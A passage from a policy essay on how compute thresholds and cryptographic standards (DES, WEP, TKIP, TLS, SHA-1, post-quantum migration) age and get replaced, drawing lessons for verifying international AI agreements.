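In practice, the second remedy depends on somebody noticing the model. Caputo points out that the EU's AI Office has limited staff and no clear list of which models to examine, so he expects the 10^25 figure to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests. This arrangement worked while a handful of well-known companies made all the leading models. If many more companies could make them, officials would have to search among models that the filter had excluded. The defence is therefore stronger against the objection that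 the threshold catches harmless models than against the objection that it misses dangerous ones.

It does not help at all when the compute threshold is itself the rule. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and provides no later test that could clear a harmless model or catch a dangerous one trained with too little compute to be monitored. Such a treaty needs a much more dependable way to change the threshold.

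### Who can change the number

The US executive branch has changed the limits often and quickly. The President revised the limits on computers seven times between 1993 and January 2002. Officials have revised the controls on AI chips repeatedly since 2022. They adopted a new measure in 2023, added controls on high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, issued the Diffusion Rule in January 2025, abandoned it that May, and loosened the policy in January 2026. The last change took effect on the day it was published, without prior public comment.

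When companies asked for more time to prepare for the 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile the equipment. The Bureau issued the rule first, then invited comments and used them in the revision a year later. It received 43 responses on 78 topics. One commenter complained that only a small group of experts could understand the rule. The Bureau disagreed but simplified the calculation.

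Congress had tried to slow the process for computers. A 1997 law required the President to justify each new limit in a report on foreign availability, military uses and the effect on national security. Exporters had to notify the government when they sold computers above one of the limits. Changes to that limit could take effect only after 180 days, which Congress later cut to 60. The reports achieved little. GAO found that the August 2000 report covered 22 of 172 known military uses below the new limit, and that the December 2001 report contained little relevant analysis of military uses. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the report on the new formula did not fully meet the requirements either.

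The law also kept officials using the old unit. In 2002 the Commerce Department told GAO that replacing MTOPS would require a change in the statute, so it kept raising a threshold that almost everyone considered meaningless. The White House (2006) eventually notified Congress of a new level in weighted teraflops under the existing law. Other countries had to agree as well. In 2002 the threshold set by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates such controls by consensus, was still 28,000 MTOPS, while the United States had raised its own to 190,000. The group's members unanimously accepted the new formula in December 2005.

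Frequent changes can also leave people unsure which rule applies. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to companies with headquarters in China, even if the chips go to another country. The Diffusion Rule moved part of this requirement to a different section of the regulations, and then the government announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. In guidance dated May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had to explain where the requirement now appeared in the regulations. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a law firm's note to clients, confirmed that the requirement "remains fully in force".

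The EU chose a more orderly way to update its threshold. The AI Act lets the Commission change the 10^25 figure by a delegated act, which the Commission adopts by itself and which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. Some treaties allow similar changes to their lists of controlled items. The AI Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for example because algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission can also add other indicators, so it could give more weight to test results or to computation at inference without asking the Parliament to rewrite the law.

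The Commission was slower to use this power than American officials were to use theirs. When the obligations began to apply in August 2025, a year after the Act became law, the threshold was still 10^25. By the threefold estimate, achieving the same ability then took a third as much computation as it had a year earlier. A stable threshold helps companies that plan training runs months ahead, and the Commission may reasonably have wanted some experience before changing it. But "when necessary" sets no deadline, and the Commission itself must decide whether its threshold is out of date.

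California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year from 2027 and recommend changes. The department cannot make those changes itself, so an outdated threshold would stay in force until the legislature acted.

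## DES and WEP

A legislature can correct an outdated threshold by amending the law, but a number built into equipment is harder to correct because somebody also has to replace or modify every device that uses it. Two older security standards had this problem: the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which protected US government data and bank transfers from 1977, and Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), the first encryption method for Wi-Fi. They kept data secret rather than checking claims, so they were not verification protocols, but both have gone from design to withdrawal, which no AI verification scheme has yet done.

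### A key that could not grow

DES encrypts data in blocks of 64 bits. The method is public, so secrecy depends on the key, a string of bits that the sender and receiver share. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintained the standard. Its *Data Encryption Standard (DES)* (1999) specifies a 64-bit key in which eight bits serve only to detect errors. The other 56 allow 2^56, or about 7.2 × 10^16, different keys.

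An attacker who has one block of the original data and its encrypted form can try keys until one turns the first into the second. At 90 billion keys a second, trying them all takes

(7.2 × 10^16) / (9 × 10^10) ≈ 800,000 seconds,

or about nine days. On average, the attacker finds the key halfway through. Each extra bit would double the work, but users could not add any, because DES devices had to share one key length to communicate. The government at first approved only hardware versions, so manufacturers built that length into their chips.

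### The estimates of 1976

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, of Stanford University, warned that the DES key was too short before the government adopted the standard. Diffie (1998), in *Foreword to Cracking DES*, recalls first estimating that a $650 million machine could find a key in a week. By the time they published their analysis in 1977, they had designed a $20 million machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, that could complete a full search in 20 hours.

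They had presented a draft at a government workshop in August 1976. According to Meissner (1976), in *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology*, they estimated the cost at about $5,000 per key, expected it to fall to perhaps $50 within ten years, and recommended a key of 128 to 256 bits.

Other participants estimated that a million-chip machine would cost $72 million, could not be ready before 1990, and had only a 10 to 20 percent chance of working. But they also described a $13.5 million machine that would search all the keys in three months and could be ready by 1982, with a 60 percent chance of success. A three-month search would be too slow to interfere with a bank transfer, but it could still expose records that stay sensitive for years.

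Chip makers objected to a longer key because the existing design already nearly filled a chip, and they expected the change to delay production by one or two years. According to a forecast presented at the same workshop, the number of logic gates on a chip would grow from about 3,000 in 1975 to 250,000 in 1981. The manufacturing limit was therefore likely to disappear within a few years, but the key length would last as long as the standard.

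At a second workshop the following month, Hellman argued that the computer time needed for a calculation was falling tenfold every five years. The chairman replied that the earlier estimates had accounted for such trends. Walter Tuchman, who led the design of DES at IBM, thought a search machine would cost about $200 million and that nobody would build one. Branstad, Gait and Katzke (1977) record in *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* that the mathematics group would have preferred 64 bits but did not think the improvement justified the cost and delay. Users who needed more security could encrypt their data two or three times.

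If the cost of a search falls tenfold every five years, each extra bit keeps an attack above a given cost for about another year and a half. Eight more bits would have added 12 years, and a 128-bit key would have added more than a century. That seems worth a delay of one or two years, though a government with almost no encryption for its civilian data had reason to hurry.

Officials originally estimated that DES would last 15 years, with a review every five, according to NIST's retrospective *Data Encryption Standard*. Critics objected that some data would stay sensitive for longer than five years, and that DES would be very hard to change once it was widely used.

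### The search becomes cheap

*Efficient DES Key Search* (Wiener, 1994) described a $1 million machine that would find a DES key in an average of 3.5 hours. In 1997, volunteers using computers across the internet won a prize by finding a key in five months. Early in 1998, another group took 39 days.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, then built a machine for less than $250,000 to refute US officials who said breaking DES would take months on multimillion-dollar networks. In July 1998 the machine tested 88 billion keys a second and found the right one after 56 hours. EFF was somewhat lucky, because the machine had searched only about a quarter of the possible keys. Six months later, the same machine and nearly 100,000 personal computers found another key in 22 hours and 15 minutes, according to EFF's *Cracking DES*.

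Diffie and Hellman were right that the cost of finding a key would fall, but they expected it to fall sooner than it did. Their figures of $20 million for a machine and $5,000 for a key imply that the machine would find 4,000 keys, which would take about four and a half years. Over the same period, EFF's machine would find about 360 keys, at roughly $700 each. That was well above the $50 Diffie and Hellman had expected by about 1986, although most of EFF's money went on one-time design costs and a second machine would have been much cheaper.

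DES is a fair example of obsolescence because exhaustive search, though an attack, was already known when the government adopted DES and became practical because computing got cheaper. DES equipment worked in 1998 exactly as it had in 1977, so it gave users no sign of the failure. They learned of the problem because EFF wanted publicity, whereas an intelligence agency with the same machine would have kept it secret.

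### Seven years from the machine to the withdrawal

The government reviewed DES in 1983, 1987 and 1993, and reaffirmed it each time. In 1993, NIST said it would consider stronger alternatives at the next review, in 1998. It started work on a successor in 1997 and approved the result, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), in November 2001. AES offers keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits.

NIST withdrew DES on 19 May 2005, almost seven years after EFF's demonstration. The Federal Register's *Announcing Approval of the Withdrawal of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 46-3* (2005) records that one industry organisation and two individuals still opposed the withdrawal, citing large investments in DES technology. Others asked for a timetable for replacing DES devices embedded in other products. A 1997 survey had found DES in 747 encryption products. Diffie had predicted in 1998 that investment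 in equipment would outweigh any proof of insecurity, and that people would persuade themselves DES was good enough.

The five-year reviews gave officials regular opportunities to start on a replacement, but they did not prevent the problem, because developing AES took about four years and installing it then took more time. To have a successor in use by 1998, NIST would have had to start no later than the 1993 review, when DES still seemed adequate.

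Withdrawal also doesn't protect messages that somebody has already recorded. NIST advised agencies to re-encrypt their stored data with a stronger method, but nobody could do that for copies an adversary already had.

### Triple DES

In the meantime, NIST relied on a method that the designers of DES had foreseen in the 1970s. Triple DES uses the old algorithm three times, with keys K₁, K₂ and K₃. If E means encrypting and D means decrypting, a block of data P becomes

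C = E(K₃, D(K₂, E(K₁, P))).

The middle step of Triple DES runs DES backwards, which lets a new device communicate with an old one. If all three keys are the same, the decryption cancels the first encryption, leaving ordinary DES.

Using DES twice would add much less security than the 1976 workshop had hoped. An attacker could encrypt a known block with every possible first key, decrypt its encrypted form with every possible second key, and look for a match. This takes only about twice as many operations as breaking DES once, although it needs an enormous amount of memory. For the same reason, Triple DES with three different keys has a strength of about 112 bits rather than 168, which still makes it 2^56 times as strong as DES.

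In 1999 NIST made Triple DES its preferred method and allowed ordinary DES only in older systems. It told agencies that had to buy equipment for those systems to choose Triple DES products where feasible and run them in single-DES mode. Agencies could then replace their devices one at a time and switch to the stronger method once all were ready. But until they switched, a device sold as Triple DES gave only the protection of DES. *Recommendation for the Triple Data Encryption Algorithm (TDEA) Block Cipher* (Barker and Mouha, 2017), the final version of the specification, forbids using three identical keys, which makes Triple DES equivalent to DES.

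Triple DES lengthened the key but kept the 64-bit block. Because the block is so short, two encrypted blocks under the same key will eventually match by chance, and in common ways of using the cipher, each match reveals something about the original data. The chance of at least one match is roughly 40 percent after 2^32 blocks, or about 34 gigabytes. Sending that much data would have taken about eleven months on a 9,600-bit-per-second line but takes less than five minutes on a gigabit connection.

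Faster networks therefore made the block size obsolete, much as faster computers had made the key length obsolete. In 2012 NIST limited users to encrypting 2^32 blocks with each set of three different keys. In 2016, Bhargavan and Leurent showed in *On the Practical (In-)Security of 64-bit Block Ciphers* that repeated encrypted blocks could expose a secret login token after several hundred gigabytes of web traffic. NIST reduced the limit to 2^20 blocks, or about 8 megabytes, in 2017. This lowers the chance of a repeat to one in 34 million, but a busy connection would have to change keys constantly.

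NIST (2023) describes Triple DES as an "interim replacement" for DES. In 1999, the agency expected Triple DES and AES to coexist during a gradual transition to AES, and NIST's *SP 800-67, Revision 1* (2012) still provided for the use of Triple DES through 2030. But NIST disallowed Triple DES for encrypting new data after 31 December 2023 and withdrew the specification the next day, 22 years after approving AES. Agencies may still use Triple DES to decrypt old data.

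### WEP and its 24-bit value

WEP was part of the first Wi-Fi standard, which the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published in 1997. It used a cipher called RC4, which turns a key into a long stream of random-looking bits. The sender compares each bit of the message with a bit of this stream and writes 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. The receiver generates the same stream and uses it to recover the message.

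This is safe only if the sender never uses the same stream twice. Suppose the stream is 1011. The message 0110 becomes 1101, and the message 0011 becomes 1000. An eavesdropper who combines the two encrypted messages in the same way gets 0101, the same result as combining the two original messages, because the stream cancels out. Anyone who knows or can guess one message can then work out the other.

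Since all the devices on a network usually shared one WEP key, the designers added a 24-bit value to it for each packet, the unit in which a network sends data. The sender transmitted this value openly so that the receiver could produce the right stream. But 24 bits allow only 16.8 million values. If devices choose them at random, the number of packets that gives an even chance of a repeat is about

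1.18 × √(2^24) = 1.18 × 4,096 ≈ 4,800.

At early Wi-Fi's 11 megabits a second, a network continuously sending large packets would reach that number in about five seconds. Counting upwards instead of choosing at random would delay the first repeat for about five hours. However, Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner reported in *Intercepting Mobile Communications* (2001) that some network cards restarted the count at zero whenever they were switched on, and that the standard did not require a new value for each packet. They also found that an attacker could alter an encrypted packet and correct its checksum to match, because the designers had chosen a checksum meant to catch accidental errors.

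A separate problem let attackers recover the key itself. Fluhrer, Mantin and Shamir showed in *Weaknesses in the Key Scheduling Algorithm of RC4* (2001) that certain packet values make the first byte of the stream depend on a byte of the secret key. An eavesdropper can usually work out the first byte of the stream because nearly all Wi-Fi packets begin with the same byte. They can then use each packet that has one of these values to guess the key byte. The guess is right about 5 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent for a random guess, so the correct value stands out after enough packets.

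Manufacturers had by then lengthened the secret part of the WEP key from 40 bits to 104. This would have multiplied the work of an exhaustive search by 2^64, but the new attack found the key one byte at a time, so it had to find 13 bytes instead of 5. Within weeks, other researchers used it to recover a key from a real network after collecting several million packets.

WEP was flawed from the start. Its 24-bit initialization vector was too short to prevent keystreams from repeating on the networks of 1997, and cryptographers had known for decades that a keystream must not repeat. Because WEP was unsafe without any change in technology, it was broken rather than obsolete by the definitions used for AI verification. Its history resembles that of DES only in how slowly it was removed from use.

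### TKIP, a repair for existing hardware

By 2001 people owned millions of Wi-Fi devices with RC4 built into their chips. Most could not run AES fast enough, so engineers designed the Temporal Key Integrity Protocol (TKIP), which many existing devices could run after a firmware update. In 2003 the Wi-Fi Alliance, an industry group, began certifying it under the name WPA.

TKIP kept RC4 but gave it a different key for every packet, calculated from a shared secret and a 48-bit counter. A network busy enough to use up WEP's values in five hours would take almost 10,000 years to use up the counter. TKIP also added a new check against altered packets, called Michael. The old processors had little spare capacity, so Michael's designers aimed for only about 20 bits of security, which means that an attacker might succeed after roughly a million attempts. To compensate, they made the network shut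 down for a minute if it detected two forgeries within 60 seconds. A million attempts would then take about a year, although an attacker could use the same rule to keep the network offline.

As with updatable AI chips, new firmware could not make the old hardware faster. Some equipment, including many access points (the devices that connect a Wi-Fi network to the internet), could not take the new firmware.

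In June 2004 the IEEE approved a replacement based on AES and deprecated WEP, advising against its further use. The Wi-Fi Alliance required the AES method in newly certified devices from March 2006. In 2008 Beck and Tews showed how to decrypt short TKIP packets and forge a few new ones in about 15 minutes. Their attack exploited WEP's checksum, which TKIP had kept alongside Michael. The IEEE deprecated TKIP in its 2012 standard.

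### How long the old methods stayed

| Method | Official use began | Long-term successor | Official end |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 1977 | AES, November 2001 | Withdrawn May 2005 |
| Triple DES | 1999 | AES, November 2001 | Disallowed for new data after December 2023 |
| WEP | 1997 | AES-based Wi-Fi security, June 2004 | Deprecated June 2004 |
| TKIP | 2003 | AES-based Wi-Fi security, June 2004 | Deprecated 2012 |

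Both stopgaps outlived their purpose. Triple DES lasted 22 years after its successor was approved, and TKIP lasted about eight. They were still worth having, because without Triple DES banks would have had to keep using a 56-bit key while they waited for AES, and without TKIP the owners of older Wi-Fi devices would have had to buy new ones or stay with WEP. But a stopgap that works removes much of the pressure to finish the replacement. Triple DES lasted longer partly because it was much stronger than TKIP, so its users had less reason to hurry.

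Triple DES lengthened the key and TKIP lengthened the initialization vector, but both kept other parts of the old design so that existing equipment could still be used. Two of those parts, the 64-bit block in Triple DES and the checksum in TKIP, later caused new problems. A verifier who used new firmware to extend the life of an old monitoring device would need to check for similar problems in the parts the firmware could not change.

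People also used the old methods for longer than the official dates suggest, because deprecating WEP did not disable the devices that relied on it. In 2005, intruders broke into the computers of the American retailer TJX, probably through shops whose Wi-Fi still used WEP, and stole the details of at least 45 million payment cards. The payment card industry later prohibited new WEP installations after March 2009 and all use of WEP after June 2010, almost nine years after the attack on its keys became public.

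A single old device, such as a printer, could also keep part of the whole network's traffic on TKIP. Access points often ran in a mixed mode that accepted both TKIP and the AES method. Each device could use the best method it supported for its own traffic, but messages sent to all devices at once had to use a method that every device supported.

The 2009 Wi-Fi standard gave owners a more immediate reason to change, since most would never have noticed weak encryption but could notice a slow connection. It did not allow its new high speeds over connections that used WEP or TKIP, so a new laptop on an old security setting ran no faster than the previous generation's limit of 54 megabits a second.

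## TLS and the replacement of cryptography on the internet

Unlike the devices on a Wi-Fi network, the browsers and servers on the web have no single owner who could pay to replace them all. A browser has to connect to millions of servers, some of whose owners have not updated their software for ten years. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts connections to "https" addresses, therefore lets each browser and server choose their cryptography at the start of every connection. TLS and its predecessor, Secure Sockets Layer (SSL), included rules for introducing new versions. Many servers did not follow these rules, and browsers worked around the problem in a way that let attackers weaken the encryption.

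### How a browser and a server agree

In the versions of TLS before 2018, a connection began with an exchange called the handshake:

1. The client, usually a browser, sends the highest version number it supports, a random value, and a list of the combinations of algorithms it can use.
2. The server picks the highest version that both sides support and one combination from the list, and sends a random value of its own.
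3. The server sends a certificate, in which a company that browsers trust vouches for the server's public key. The two sides then use public-key cryptography to agree on a shared secret.
4. Each side sends a check value, calculated from the secret and everything that both have sent so far. If an attacker has altered the list on the way, the values don't match and the connection ends.

Inside the messages, SSL 3.0 has the number 3.0, TLS 1.0 has 3.1, and so on up to 3.3 for TLS 1.2. If a client offered 3.3 to a server from 1999 that supported only 3.1, the server should have answered 3.1, and the two would then have used TLS 1.0.

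### The retry and POODLE

Many servers instead closed the connection when they received a version number they did not recognise. Their programmers had not noticed the mistake because no client sent higher numbers when they tested the software. Years later, when browsers began to offer newer versions, connections to these servers failed. Users blamed the new browser because the old one had worked, so browser makers made their software retry with older versions. If a connection failed with TLS 1.2, the browser tried 1.1, then 1.0, and finally SSL 3.0.

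The check value in the last step of the handshake covers only one connection, so it cannot reveal that an earlier attempt failed. In a downgrade attack, someone on the same café network could block the first three attempts, and the browser would treat the server as outdated. The two machines would then use SSL 3.0, which dates from 1996, even though both supported TLS 1.2.

In October 2014, Möller, Duong and Kotowicz, three researchers at Google, showed in *This POODLE Bites* what an attacker could gain. SSL 3.0 encrypts data in blocks and fills the last block with padding, but the receiver checks only the final byte of the padding. With 16-byte blocks, the attacker can arrange for the last block to consist entirely of padding, so that its final byte must be 15. The attacker then replaces this block with a copy of an earlier encrypted block, Cᵢ, whose last byte belongs to the user's login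 cookie. The server decrypts the copy and combines it with the block before it, Cₙ₋₁. About once in 256 attempts the final byte happens to come out as 15 and the server accepts the message. The attacker then knows that the byte of the cookie is

15 ⊕ (last byte of Cₙ₋₁) ⊕ (last byte of Cᵢ₋₁),

where ⊕ is the same bit-by-bit comparison that WEP uses to encrypt. A script on a malicious web page can make the browser repeat the request as often as necessary, so a 16-byte cookie takes about 4,096 requests.

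Mozilla estimated at the time that Firefox used SSL 3.0 for about 0.3 percent of its encrypted connections. But nearly every browser and most servers still accepted it, so the attack threatened the other 99.7 percent too. Users would not have noticed an attack, because the page loaded normally.

An attacker could also weaken the algorithms without changing the version. In the 1990s, US export rules led software makers to include deliberately weak algorithms for foreign customers, and many servers still accepted them 20 years later. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) described an attack called Logjam, which replaces the client's request with one for a 512-bit key exchange. About 8 percent of the million most popular sites accepted such requests. After a week of initial computation, the researchers could find a connection's secret in about a minute, and anyone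 with the secret can calculate the check values meant to expose tampering. The check is therefore only as strong as the weakest algorithm that both sides will accept.

Engineers first repaired the retry. When retrying, a browser added a special value to its list of algorithms, and a server that supported a newer version refused the connection when it received the value. Old servers ignored it, as they ignored any unknown algorithm, and still connected. Browser makers also dropped SSL 3.0 within months and later removed the retry.

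### Ossification

Engineers call the underlying problem protocol ossification. A standard permits a wide range of messages, but real traffic at any given time uses only some of them. Programmers test their software against real traffic, and some of that software comes to depend on receiving only those messages. The other messages then stop working, even though the standard still permits them.

Surveys found that roughly 3 percent of servers failed when a client offered version 3.4, the number that TLS 1.3 should have had. Filtering devices also cause failures. Companies and schools install them between their users and the internet, and some inspect the handshake and block anything unfamiliar. Early in 2017 Google turned on a draft of TLS 1.3 in Chrome, but had to turn it off again because school laptops behind one maker's filters lost their connections.

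The same thing could happen to a treaty that provided for new kinds of permitted AI workload. If operators declared no new kinds for several years, the verifiers' software might come to reject any kind it had never received, even though the treaty allowed it.

### The repairs in TLS 1.3

Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2018) permanently fixes the old version field in the client's message at 3.3, the number for TLS 1.2. A TLS 1.3 client lists the versions it supports in an extension, an optional part of the message. New servers read the extension, while older servers skip it, read 3.3 in the old field and use TLS 1.2.

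During the handshake, the client and server also exchange a session number and an extra message, neither of which TLS 1.3 needs, so that the connection looks to filtering devices like TLS 1.2 resuming an earlier session. TLS 1.3 also encrypts more of the handshake than TLS 1.2 does, including the certificate, so devices between the client and server cannot come to depend on that data.

A marker in the server's random value protects against downgrades. If a server that supports TLS 1.3 negotiates TLS 1.2, it sets the last eight bytes of this value to the letters DOWNGRD followed by a byte with the value 1. A client that offered TLS 1.3 and receives the marker ends the connection, because the marker shows that someone has interfered. An attacker cannot remove the marker, because the server signs the random value. The exception is an old form of key exchange, abolished in TLS 1.3, in which the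 server signs nothing. A server that does not support TLS 1.3 would produce the same eight bytes by chance once in 2^64 connections.

Ossification also slowed the introduction of Chrome's check for the marker. Some filtering devices open their own connection to the server and copy the server's random value, including the marker, into their connection with the user. Chrome would have treated those connections as attacks, so Google introduced the check in stages while manufacturers fixed the devices.

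### GREASE and the rules for extensible protocols

Disguising TLS 1.3 as an older version helped it spread, but the new version extension could ossify just as the old version field had. David Benjamin of Google designed a remedy called GREASE (Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility), which became a published specification in 2020. It reserves 16 meaningless values in each of several fields, including the lists of versions and algorithms. A browser picks some at random and includes them in its handshake. Servers should ignore values they don't recognise, so a correct server connects normally. A faulty server fails as soon as its maker tests it with Chrome, when the fault is still easy to fix, instead of ten years later when somebody introduces a real new value.

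GREASE works only for the kinds of novelty it imitates. Its values are short, so it did not expose servers that could not handle a long first message, which became a problem when post-quantum keys made that message longer. A programmer could also write software that ignores the 16 reserved values and rejects all other unknown values.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains TLS, has published general advice in two numbered documents. Housley (2015), in RFC 7696, deals with cryptographic agility, the ability to change algorithms without rebuilding the system. A protocol should:

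- label each algorithm or combination of algorithms with an identifier
- name at least one algorithm that everyone must support, in a separate document that the IETF can revise without reissuing the protocol
- protect the choice of algorithm against tampering
- offer few choices, since people rarely test the unusual ones
- provide a way of finding out when the new algorithm is in wide enough use to remove the old one

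Housley acknowledges that removing an algorithm is the hard part, because no company wants to be the first whose product stops working with old equipment.

RFC 9170 (Thomson and Pauly, 2021) covers protocol extension in general. Its main rule is that a mechanism for change must be used regularly to keep working, and ideally the protocol's ordinary operation should depend on it. For example, TLS has a field that tells the server which site the client wants. Its designers allowed for several types of name but only ever defined one, and so much software now assumes that type that adding a second is no longer practical. When nothing real needs changing, Thomson and Pauly recommend using the mechanism artificially, as in GREASE. They also advise designers to have few extension points, state which parts will never change, encrypt whatever outsiders do not need to read, and make sure that failure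 reports reach someone who can fix the problem.

NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) takes a wider view than Housley. It says that hardware, firmware and whole infrastructures must also be able to change, and that operations must continue during the change. TLS shows why this matters, because its messages could specify a new algorithm long before most equipment could use one.

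### Twelve years to retire SHA-1

The hash function SHA-1 is a good test of agility because a better hash function was available before the first warning about SHA-1. A company that issues certificates signs the hash of each certificate rather than the certificate itself. If an attacker can make two certificates with the same hash (a collision), the company's signature on the harmless one is also valid on the other. Researchers did this in 2008 with an older hash function, MD5, and obtained a certificate that would have let them impersonate any website.

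Finding a SHA-1 collision by trial and error takes about 2^80 attempts. In February 2005 Wang, Yin and Yu announced a method that needed 2^69. This was still more computation than anyone could carry out, but it was about 2,000 times less than the designers had intended an attack to require.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2002 | NIST publishes SHA-256, the eventual replacement |
| February 2005 | Wang, Yin and Yu announce their attack |
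| 2006 | NIST tells US agencies to stop signing with SHA-1 by the end of 2010, a date it later moves to the end of 2013 |
| November 2013 | Microsoft says Windows will reject SHA-1 certificates from 2017 |
| September 2014 | Google announces increasingly visible warnings in Chrome |
| January 2016 | Certificate companies must stop issuing SHA-1 certificates |
| January 2017 | Chrome stops accepting them from public certificate companies |
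| 23 February 2017 | Researchers publish the first collision |

The collision took about 2^63 operations, equivalent to 6,500 years on one processor and 110 years on one graphics chip. Chrome had stopped accepting the certificates only four weeks earlier. But the collision only produced two files with the same hash, and forging a certificate requires a harder type of collision. Researchers produced that type in 2020, about three years after Chrome's change.

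Most of the migration happened in the last three of the twelve years. For the first eight, every site had a reason to wait, because older browsers could not read SHA-256 certificates. A site that switched lost some visitors, and the rest saw no benefit. Chrome's warnings reversed this incentive by making sites that kept SHA-1 look unsafe to their customers. By October 2016, fewer than 1 percent of Firefox's encrypted connections used SHA-1.

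Some devices could not switch from SHA-1 to SHA-256. Facebook estimated in late 2015 that 3 to 7 percent of browsers in use did not support SHA-256, many of them on old phones in poor countries. In early 2016 the payment company Worldpay found that thousands of its card terminals would stop working without new SHA-1 certificates, so Mozilla let a certificate company issue it a few more. SHA-1 has lasted longer outside the web. NIST has given federal agencies until the end of 2030 to stop using it for any purpose, 25 years after the first attack.

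Commitments in AI verification also rely on hash functions. An operator that could find collisions might prepare an honest training log and a false one with the same hash, commit to that hash, and decide later which log to show. Either log would match the commitment.

### The case against negotiation

Some cryptographers draw the opposite lesson from this history. They argue that a protocol should offer no choice of algorithms, because POODLE and Logjam were possible when both sides could still choose something weak. Donenfeld (2017) took this approach in *WireGuard*, a virtual private network, which links distant computers through an encrypted tunnel. WireGuard has one method of key exchange, one cipher and one hash function. If any of them turns out to be weak, Donenfeld expects every user to install a new version of the whole protocol.

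The first version of WireGuard had fewer than 4,000 lines of code, few enough for one person to review, while older alternatives had hundreds of thousands. An attacker cannot force WireGuard to downgrade to weaker algorithms because it supports only one set. TLS 1.2, by contrast, had more than 300 registered combinations of algorithms, most of which nobody had analysed thoroughly. Adam Langley, then a cryptographer at Google, argued in *Cryptographic Agility* (2016) that this flexibility had caused serious problems. He advised designers to "have one joint and keep it well oiled", meaning that a protocol should have a single point where it can change, and that this point should be used regularly.

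Defenders of negotiation can reply that Donenfeld's approach works only where somebody can make everyone update. Suppose a fraction p of the devices in a network has installed a new version that cannot communicate with the old one. Two devices chosen at random can connect only if both have switched or neither has, so the share of pairs that still work is

p² + (1 − p)².

Without negotiation, only 50 percent of device pairs can connect when half the devices have switched to the new algorithm, and only 82 percent can when 90 percent have switched. With negotiation, every pair can connect throughout the transition, although only 81 percent of pairs use the new algorithm when 90 percent of devices have switched.

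| | Negotiating algorithms | Replacing the whole protocol |
|---|---|---|
| During the change | Old and new devices connect | Old and new devices cannot connect |
| A device that nobody updates | Keeps the old algorithm in use, and may expose others to downgrades | Loses its connection |
| What reviewers must examine | Every permitted combination, and the choice between them | One combination |
| If an algorithm breaks suddenly | Administrators can switch it off the same day, if a second one is already installed | Everyone waits for new software |
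| Usual kind of failure | Silent | Loud |

A company with 500 laptops can move them all to a new version of WireGuard over a weekend. The web could not replace its cryptography that quickly, and neither could banks with equipment like the DES devices of the 1990s. An operator can ease the change by running both versions for a while, but this brings back negotiation, although with two options instead of 300. Each device has to choose a version, and an attacker may try to influence the choice.

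The two approaches have become more alike. TLS 1.3 kept negotiation but cut the number of cipher suites to five, of which browsers normally offer three. WireGuard can use an extra secret key that two users have shared in advance. Donenfeld included this option partly as protection against quantum computers, and other developers have since used it to add post-quantum key exchange without changing WireGuard itself.

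For AI verification, the number of owners matters more than the number of devices. A company can replace a protocol on a set date because it has one management. Two states that run a few hundred data centres between them could in principle do the same on an agreed date, and a fixed protocol would be easier for each side to inspect, but either state could refuse the new version.

### Preparing for quantum computers

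TLS now has to replace its public-key cryptography, the part that lets two computers with no shared secret agree on one and check each other's signatures. A large enough quantum computer could break all the older public-key methods in common use. No such computer exists yet, but an adversary can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it later. In August 2024 NIST published standards for three post-quantum replacements: ML-KEM for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures.

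Because the new algorithms have had less scrutiny than the old ones, most sites that adopt ML-KEM combine it with an older method in a hybrid key exchange. Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a memorandum from the White House budget director to federal agencies, sets out the steps in TLS 1.3:

1. The client's first message contains two public values, one for an elliptic-curve method such as X25519 and one for ML-KEM.
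2. A server that supports both replies with a value for each.
3. Each side calculates two secrets, joins them together, and derives the encryption keys from the result.

An attacker has to break both methods in a hybrid to find the keys. But Vought calls hybrids an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap", because they add code, which creates more room for mistakes.

Hybrid key exchanges also make the first message much longer. An X25519 value takes 32 bytes, and adding ML-KEM-768 brings the total to 1,216, which usually makes the whole message too long for one internet packet. When Chrome turned on a hybrid by default in April 2024, some servers and filtering devices dropped the connection because their developers had assumed that the first message would arrive in a single packet, although no standard required this.

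Signatures grow even more. According to slides by Regenscheid (2026) of NIST, an RSA-3072 public key and signature each take 384 bytes, while the smallest version of ML-DSA has a public key of 1,312 bytes and a signature of 2,420. In a web connection that carries five signatures and two public keys, their total size would rise from 2.7 kilobytes to about 14.7.

### Deployment and deadlines

Key exchange has moved quickly to post-quantum cryptography. By late October 2025, more than half of the human traffic reaching Cloudflare, a company that handles connections for a large part of the web, used post-quantum encryption. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) reports that most web servers and browsers now support ML-KEM, a post-quantum key exchange standard, as do the messaging services Signal and iMessage. A few companies control most browsers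 and much of the hosting, so they could switch on post-quantum key exchange for everyone else.

Post-quantum signatures are much rarer. Delaying them does less harm, because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once a working quantum computer exists, but can't forge signatures until then. Government systems have also been slow to change. According to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026), an October 2026 GAO report found that none of 24 large US agencies had fully carried out three preparatory steps.

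The main American deadlines include those in the President's order of June 2026, which covers the most important civilian systems (Federal Register, 2026). Vought's memorandum adds a date for TLS 1.3. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) gives the purchasing rule for national security systems.

| Deadline | Systems | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
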